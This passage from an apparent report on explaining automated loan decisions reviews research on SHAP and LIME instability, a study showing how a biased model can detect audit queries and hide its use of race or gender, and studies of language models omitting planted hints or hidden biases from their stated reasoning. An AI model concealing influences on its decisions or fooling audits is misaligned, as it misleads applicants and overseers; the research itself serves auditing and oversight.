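The numbers behind these changing lists moved very little, but the top features often had nearly equal shares, so a small change was enough to reorder them. A letter that lists only the main reasons doesn't show how close the others were. A lender also couldn't use its model's confidence to tell whether a ranking is stable, because Hwang and colleagues found unstable rankings even for predictions made with very high confidence.

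Replacing the background sample with a few typical profiles can give steadier answers. But on the borrower data, the resulting lists of top reasons often differed substantially from those SHAP gave with the full background. For a decision tree, 89% of comparisons exceeded the researchers' threshold for disagreement, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The researchers note that this disagreement may not be an error, since changing the background changes the question being answered. Even so, a lender could use this method to make its letters consistent without making them more accurate answers to the question it meant to ask.

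Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary. One run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. That is fast enough for a lender to run the method for everyone it refuses.

The way a lender records its data can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studied a model that predicts from American census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands, without changing the model. The prediction changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people studied. For 45% to 94% of the 120, the prediction stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by an unusually large amount.

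The order of the reasons barely changed, however, and the top three typically stayed the same, so a letter listing them would usually have been unchanged. When Patel repeated LIME, its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's, and in four of the six conditions the effect of the age bands was no larger than this random variation. LIME's own measure of fit hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. This test covered only one feature in one model, but Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, had already found that choices about how to represent features can shift SHAP's results, and warned that someone could use them to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

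### When two methods disagree

A lender can check an explanation by comparing several methods, but the methods may disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

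The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven facts about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But when the researchers divided photographs into patches, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches.

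"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" asked data scientists how they resolve conflicts between explanation methods. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method (often SHAP), or did not know what to do. A lender that settles disagreements this way would struggle to justify its choice of explanation to a regulator.

Two explanations can disagree and both be true of the formula, because they measure different things. A gradient would show that Ana's income matters, because a small rise in it raises her score. SHAP gives her income a share of zero if the reference has the same income.

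*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would make developers' work easier, but two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Reducing disagreement could also remove a useful sign that an explanation may be wrong.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Some explanation methods are wrong, but their errors are easy to miss because the results look sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that explain image classifiers by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. They reasoned that if the highlighting depends on what the model has learned, erasing that learning should change it.

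They therefore replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The highlighted pictures from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, even after all the learned numbers had been replaced. The pictures from Gradients and another method, GradCAM, did change. Two further methods gave pictures in which the original bird was still visible after much of the randomisation, although the values used to draw them had changed substantially.

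In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might have the label "seven", and trained a network to memorise them. The network did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. They compare such methods to an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using any model. Its outline of a bird still looks like a good explanation of why a network classified the image as a bird.

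This experiment is now eight years old, and researchers run it routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to its own highlighting method and found that the pictures changed greatly, as they should.

A lender could run the same test on its letters by scrambling its model and checking whether the stated reasons change. A stock letter that always cites a short credit history would fail. Passing would not show that the reasons are correct, because an explanation can change with the model and still describe it wrongly.

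### Hiding a biased model

The failures described so far were accidental, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could deliberately make explanation methods fail.

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. For example, mixing one applicant's details with another's could produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such cases and built it into a model that decided by race or gender alone when a case looked real, but used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations from LIME and SHAP therefore mostly reflected the harmless feature, even though the model judged real people by race or gender.

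The researchers tried this on data about defendants, using a model that relied only on race. When they built the model to fool LIME, a meaningless feature they had invented became the top reason for 100% of the people in the test. When they built it to fool SHAP, race was no longer the top reason for 84%. The corresponding figures were 91% and 85% on German credit data, with a model that relied only on gender.

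The trick has limits. The versions that fooled SHAP matched the original biased model on only 75% to 91% of real cases, because the detector sometimes mistook real people for artificial ones. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so in that case an auditor could have spotted a problem by comparing the two methods. Researchers have since worked on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), which combines ideas from both methods.

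An auditor could also avoid artificial cases by comparing real applicants such as Dev and Gwen, who differ only in their postcodes. A model that treats real people unfairly has to treat them differently, however it treats invented ones. Finding enough such pairs is difficult, particularly when a model uses hundreds of features.

### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Applicants often want to know what would happen if they changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods cannot in general show this.

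Under the lender's formula, Ana's income of 40,000 euros contributes 16 points and a reference income of 60,000 euros contributes 24, so the SHAP value for her income is −8. Another formula could give the same points at those two incomes but dip to 14 at 45,000 euros. The SHAP value would still be −8, but an extra 5,000 euros would lower Ana's score by two points, whereas it would raise her score by two under the lender's formula. Nobody can tell from the −8 alone which formula produced it.

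The theorem covers all methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and when features don't interact, each feature's share must depend on that feature alone. It also requires a flexible type of model, such as an ordinary neural network. Suppose someone uses the shares to decide between two possible ways the model might behave near the applicant. Then

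sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the person detects a particular behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often they rule it out when it is absent. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin scores ½ on each, for a total of 1, so using the shares is no better than guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to determine whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

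SHAP's arithmetic is still correct despite the theorem. Ana's income accounts for eight points of the difference between her and somebody who earns 60,000 euros. But if the lender uses this figure to advise her to earn a little more, it is implying that a small raise would improve her result under its model, which the figure does not show.

### The case for logic-based explanations

A more fundamental criticism is that SHAP can assign zero importance to the feature that determined the decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives several examples, including one that is easy to adapt to lending.

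A lender gives 10 points to everyone who has a guarantor. Applicants without a guarantor get 15 points if they have savings and −5 if they don't. Finn has both a guarantor and savings, so he scores 10. If the four combinations of guarantor and savings are equally common, the average score is 7.5 overall, 10 among applicants with a guarantor, and 12.5 among those with savings.

If we learn about Finn's guarantor first, his expected score rises from 7.5 to 10. If we learn about his savings first, it rises to 12.5, and the guarantor then lowers it to 10. The guarantor's two effects, +2.5 and −2.5, cancel out, so SHAP assigns 0 to the guarantor and 2.5 to the savings. Yet the guarantor guaranteed Finn's score of 10, so his savings made no difference to it.

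This lender's rule is odd because having a guarantor hurts people with savings. The cancellation depends on this odd effect. It could not happen to Ana's missed payment, because a missed payment never raises anybody's score. But Létoffé and colleagues also construct smooth models with the same problem, and a lender with an opaque model may not know whether its rules are odd.

One proposal replaces SHAP's averages with logic. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the outcome, whatever the other features are. For Finn, that set contains only the guarantor. The proposal still ranks features with the Shapley formula, but v(S) is now 1 if the facts in S guarantee the outcome and 0 if they don't. The guarantor gets 1 and the savings get 0.

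For Ana's refusal, the answer depends on which incomes the lender considers possible. If they go up to 60,000 euros, her two marks do not guarantee a refusal, because somebody with that income and both marks would score 13. All three facts are needed to guarantee it, so each gets ⅓. If incomes go up to only 50,000 euros, nobody with both marks can score more than 9, so the marks alone guarantee the refusal. Each mark gets ½, and her income is irrelevant. The new method therefore still has a setting, the range of possible incomes, that can change the reasons in Ana's letter.

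It does have the advantage of making a definite claim. If Ana is told "Your missed payment and your postcode rule out a loan at any income up to 50,000 euros", she could refute it by finding one counterexample. But for complicated models, the software can check the claim only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee covers only that sample. Researchers also have no fast way to calculate the new scores exactly, so their program estimates them.

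Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods' top features on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a well-known set of flower measurements, so their finding of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap does not show which method is at fault. They call a SHAP score misleading when it conflicts with their logical definition of relevance, but how Finn differs from the average applicant is a different question. Their criticism is most persuasive for refusal letters, because an applicant who reads that a feature didn't matter will assume it could not have changed the result.

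### When attributions are still informative

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning, so nobody can use them to contest a decision. This overlooks a constraint on SHAP: the shares it assigns to input features must add up to the difference between the model's actual output and the reference output. The constraint is weak, however, because very different models can satisfy it with the same shares.

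Knowing something about the model can make the shares much more useful. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the common methods correctly describe how a linear model behaves. For other models, a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. A lender could also build its model so that the score never falls as income rises. That would rule out the formula with the dip, and Ana could safely conclude that earning more would not lower her score.

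Attributions can also help people who can check them. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified internet posts as about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The researchers could confirm the problem in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them about atheism.

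An explanation method can be reliable enough for a developer looking for faults but not for a refusal letter. A developer misled by LIME can check the training data and might lose an afternoon. An applicant cannot check the data and may act on a false reason for years.

For a letter, the lender can often skip attributions and test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough repeated runs can reveal whether an output depends on a feature, which attribution shares alone cannot guarantee. In their example, a test needs about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the cases where a model responds to a group of ten pixels, with no false alarms.

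Ana's lender needs to run the removal test only three times, and Ana would get the loan each time. The lender can then tell her that removing either mark would have been enough, without choosing an average applicant or deciding how much each mark contributed. With 20 possible marks, though, there would be more than a million combinations, and someone would have to choose which ones to try.

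## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

Ana's lender could replace its formula with a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Given Ana's application and the bank's lending policy, the model would produce a decision and a letter giving reasons. The lender would no longer need LIME or SHAP to get an explanation, but it would still have to find out whether the explanation was true.

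### A stated reason is more text

LIME and SHAP base their explanations on a model's real outputs, which constrain those explanations at least loosely. The reason a language model gives for its own decision has no similar constraint. The model writes it as it writes anything else, by continuing the text so far. It can write a plausible reason for refusing almost anyone, and no step compares that reason with the calculation behind the refusal.

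Researchers can sometimes observe a mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal calculations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal calculations combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup. People also misreport their own reasons, but a lender would not issue a loan officer's guess about her motives as a technical record.

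The stated reason can also change from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input. If Ana and a regulator each asked why the model refused her, they might get different answers.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons afterwards

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each new piece of text based on the text before it, so these steps can affect the decision. If the model writes "one missed payment, so high risk" and then refuses Ana, those words may have helped cause the refusal. A reason that the model writes after the decision cannot have caused it, but may still describe the cause correctly.

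Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues consider reasoning faithful only if the conclusion really depends on the steps and the steps include every important cause. In one case they describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, including an intermediate value of 0.8. Its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

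Written steps can also contain a mistake that has no effect on the answer. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the steps would get a different answer, so the model must have produced the 13 through some process that the steps don't show.

### Planting a hint

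The standard test of faithfulness for language models checks whether an explanation mentions something that demonstrably changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
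3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

A lender could add a note to Ana's file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the note turned an approval into a refusal and the letter mentioned only her missed payment, the letter would have left out a cause.

The test goes back to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount. Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

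Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models have written that a question contained no hints while using one.

Disclosure rates vary widely among newer models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models with the same six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

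Young also found that words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This result matters more for Ana, who would see the letter but probably not the reasoning behind it. Counting words is a crude measure, because a text can mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint almost never appeared in the answer without also appearing in the reasoning. A lender that kept only the letters would therefore throw away the more informative text.

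How often a model's reasoning discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where the information came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political or ethical views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less frequent when models had to infer the views from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a summary.

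These questions were not about loans, but a lender's model would also get much of its information from bank statements and credit files that it retrieves with tools. Gema and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in disclosure between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because disclosure got worse for messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help.

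*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness of hint tests, which it calls the vanishing signal problem. As models improve, misleading hints fool them less often, so the tests yield fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores planted hints could still omit ordinary influences on its decisions from its explanations.

### Hidden factors in loan and job decisions

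Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences without planting hints. They had seven language models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. For each factor they suspected, they made two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They reported a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

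Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio, which was described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

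| Hidden factor in loan decisions | Models affected | Rise in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Minority ethnicity, or a name suggesting it | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |

These effects are small. A lender with 100,000 applicants would notice a shift of three points, but an individual applicant would not. Her rejection letter could truthfully state her debt-to-income ratio, and she would have no reason to ask whether her religion affected the decision.

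The seven models date from 2025, and the loan applications were synthetic. Another language model wrote the altered versions, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that this could affect the apparent direction of a bias. They also use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

The definition of disclosure is also generous, because an explanation that dismisses a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's background in loan decisions and called it "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that explanation would be worse than not mentioning it, but the test would not report the factor as hidden.

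### When a rule refuses and a language model writes the letter

A more cautious lender could use its formula to make the decisions and a language model only to write the letters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 models on this task. Because all the decisions followed fixed rules, Arunkumar could calculate exactly which facts caused each refusal and which changes would reverse it.

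In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, attributed the refusal to the assets alone. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

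Ana was refused a loan because of two marks against her, a missed payment and her postcode, and removing either one would get her the loan. A letter that names only the missed payment therefore still gives her something useful to do. If each mark were enough for a refusal, the same letter would lead her to repair her payment record, and she would then be refused again because of her postcode.

Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something else. When a refusal has several independent reasons, a recourse-valid explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from each.

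The test used seven sets of rules. Three covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to software, for example by setting who may edit a document. Arunkumar selected 60 refusals from each set, half with more than one reason, and collected 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had at least two reasons that the person could not avoid by changing the request, citing only one of those reasons was insufficient in 95% to 100% of cases.

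The five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons. The rates were 44% to 97% for four medium-sized open models and 23% to 70% for 11 smaller ones. Even the advanced models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more reasons.

Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason identified the explanations that would help no better than chance. Arunkumar also used other language models as judges. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they did little better, giving 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 97% of the time. An auditor who checks only whether the stated reasons are true could therefore approve thousands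 of letters that leave people no better off.

Recourse validity is a lenient measure, because an explanation can cite the right facts but recommend the wrong changes. Arunkumar had 13 of the models address the person directly, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. Between 8% and 56% of the explanations led to approval, depending on the model.

Some remedies worked much better than others. Asking three of the smaller models to tell the person what to change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. When Arunkumar calculated all the reasons and gave them to the three smaller models, 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid on average. When a stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, explained refusals without seeing the rules, the share of its explanations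 that were recourse-valid fell from 97% to 58%.

The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so these rates do not measure how often real applicants get bad advice. In 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons, depending on the programme, the applicant could do nothing to reverse the decision. Arunkumar did not test whether the models would tell applicants this.

### Whether incomplete reasoning is still useful

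Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A model performs a huge number of steps at once, so any short explanation must leave some out. In their own hint test, at least 80% of the explanations failed. But in many settings, replacing the failed reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

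They also generated many explanations for each question. With the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for two others. When the hint was a visual mark or a hidden label, generating more explanations hardly raised that chance. This suggests that only some omissions are accidents of brevity. Generating many explanations may help a developer investigate a model, but Ana gets only one letter, and it may omit the fact she would object to.

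*Thought Branches* (2025) compared hiring decisions about the same eight résumés when the candidate appeared to be a Black woman or a white man. A statistical analysis attributed, on average, 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender to which sentences appeared in the reasoning, such as ones that called the candidate overqualified. Someone who read the reasoning would see much of what led from ethnicity and gender to the decision, but would not see that ethnicity and gender had any influence.

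The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other decisions. In lending, the observer might read why a model refused Dev and then guess what it would decide about Gwen, who differs from him only in her postcode. A letter that blames his postcode should make the guess easier. They measured the benefit as

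gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of the 30 available points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues used other language models as observers and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations can contain information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack.

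But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In the income data, though, misleading explanations were associated more with education and occupation than with sex or race, so Mayne and colleagues think most reflect difficulty describing the reasoning rather than concealment of social bias.

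These results justify using self-explanations as evidence about a model, and Barez and colleagues also recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring. But the results are not enough to treat any single explanation as correct. If even 5% of a lender's letters were badly misleading, 500 of every 10,000 refused applicants would get one, and nobody could identify those letters from their wording.

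Future models may also provide less reasoning to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise reports that this ability grows as the underlying models improve.

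### What the lender can vouch for

If a formula made the decision, the lender can vouch for a letter that a language model wrote by checking every stated reason against the formula. Arunkumar recommends building the explanation from the decision rules. The lender would take Ana's missed payment and her postcode from the formula and use the language model only for the wording. The lender would still need to check that the letter contained both facts and no invented ones.

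If the language model made the decision, the lender can vouch for much less. It can record what the model received and wrote, so it can truthfully tell Ana that the model gave her missed payment as the reason. But it cannot vouch that this was why the model made the decision.

To say more, the lender has to test the decision. Suppose it runs Ana's application 100 times with her real postcode and 100 times with an unflagged one, and the model refuses her 80 times with the first and 30 times with the second. The lender can then say that her postcode made a refusal much more likely, whatever reason the letter gave. It cannot say that nothing else mattered, because a model that reads the whole application may also respond to her tone or her first name. This is a problem in the United States because a language model has no list of scored factors, and the reasons a lender discloses for a credit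 score must, as Shanklin and colleagues note, "relate only to those factors actually scored".

Having an employee sign the letter does not solve the problem if she only reads the model's reasons and finds them sensible. She would have to consider the application herself and decide on grounds she can defend. It would be cheaper to have the language model read Ana's documents and fill in the three facts the formula needs. Ana could check those facts, and the formula would supply the reasons.

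## Whether people understand explanations and notice false ones

An explanation has to be comprehensible as well as correct, meaning that its intended reader understands it and can reason from it. Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "16 − 6 − 5 = 5, threshold 10." Every figure is right, but she can't tell what counted against her. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that giving someone a complex formula is not enough to explain a decision, and even a simple formula is little use to a reader who doesn't know what the numbers stand for.

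### Testing what a reader understands

The lender could ask Ana whether she found the letter clear, but her answer would only show how she feels about it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, describe earlier work by Lage and colleagues that used three tasks instead. Adapted to lending, they require a reader to:

1. predict what the lender would decide about an application
2. say whether a given decision fits the explanation
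3. say whether a change in the application would change the decision, and how

An applicant also has to decide whether to appeal. A correct letter that people can understand should make them more likely to appeal if they have good grounds and less likely if they don't.

An examiner can mark such tests against the explanation or against the formula that made the decision. Elif understands the letter's explanation, "your credit history is too short", and would predict that a longer history would get her the loan. That prediction fits the letter but not the formula. Comparing her answer with the letter tests only whether the letter is comprehensible, while comparing it with the formula also tests whether the letter is correct. If she fails the second comparison, the examiner still has to find out whether she misread the letter or the letter was wrong.

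People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they can use it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. These heatmaps highlight the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced a model's output. The review also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heatmap to the prediction raised this to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

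People can also underrate explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to very hard science and maths problems. Those who read the model's full written reasoning were among the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet participants rated that reasoning, and summaries of it, the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

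### What different readers have to do

An explanation that works for one reader can fail for another because they have different decisions to make. Ana has to choose whether to wait, correct a mistake or complain, so she needs to know about both marks against her and why the lender counts them. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people in her position need to know a system's purpose and the norms behind it, as well as how it weighs features. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) add in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that they may need to know their legal rights.

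A caseworker who can overrule the formula needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. For example, the formula cannot take into account that Ana missed her payment because her bank's website was down. The caseworker also needs to know what consequences she herself will face if she overrules it. Mansi and colleagues make this point about doctors, who have to consider whether accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice could expose them to a lawsuit.

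Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges did not find the usual counterfactual explanations intuitive. These explanations tell Ana what would have got her the loan, but a judge has to decide whether the lender broke a particular rule. In a discrimination case, the judge wants to know whether the lender used her postcode and what for. In another study they cite, public defenders had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it, partly because they found it hard to understand how such tools are developed and used.

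An auditor could understand the formula that baffled Ana, and would want it along with the records of thousands of decisions. Her letter, even if it were clear, would be nearly useless to an auditor because one refusal cannot show how the lender treats flagged districts.

### False explanations that people trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They built a model for deciding which defendants to release on bail that used race and gender, the facts law students had already said a model should most clearly leave out. It ignored whether defendants had been in jail or missed court dates before, which the students had named as the facts a model should most clearly use.

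The researchers then wrote three sets of rules that imitated the model. Each matched at least 97% of the model's outputs, even without race and gender, because other facts could stand in for them. Each of 41 students saw either the real model or one imitation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
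|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First imitation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second imitation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third imitation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not help. Most of the effect came from leaving out race and gender, since 70% trusted the model even when no acceptable factors replaced them in the explanation. Ana's letter is like the third imitation because it names an acceptable factor and omits the one she would question.

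Language models can now easily produce persuasive false explanations. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the labels, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

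Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is less convincing, because it was not part of their registered plan, and people who start out roughly right have further to move when an explanation misleads them. Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation.

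Participants were less easily persuaded that a false headline was true when the reason did not logically support the verdict. This resistance would not protect Elif, because a short credit history is a logical reason to refuse a loan.

These explanations misdescribed the news, while Elif's misdescribes the lender's formula. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that is closer to her case. When people saw one response at a time, as applicants see one letter at a time, they found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

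### Accepting right and wrong answers

Explanations that increase trust can still be useful if they increase it more when the system is right than when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues' experiment allows this comparison because each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from the model. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement, and each of the five groups had 25 people. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

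| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results are more favourable to explanations than their conclusion, which is that explanations persuade people without informing them and that only arguments for and against really help. An argument that the answer was right led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. The full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

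Only the two-sided format clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, so it is worth testing in refusal letters. A lender could add the best point in an applicant's favour, such as "your income would have been enough if your address were not in a flagged district." An applicant whose address was wrong in the lender's records would then know that the mistake had led to the refusal.

### Errors that readers miss

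Refusal letters can mislead by omitting something or by stating something false, and readers find omissions harder to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture and a short story about a moral situation, along with an AI system's verdict and reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest in one of three ways. Each participant judged whether the reasoning in one example contained an error.

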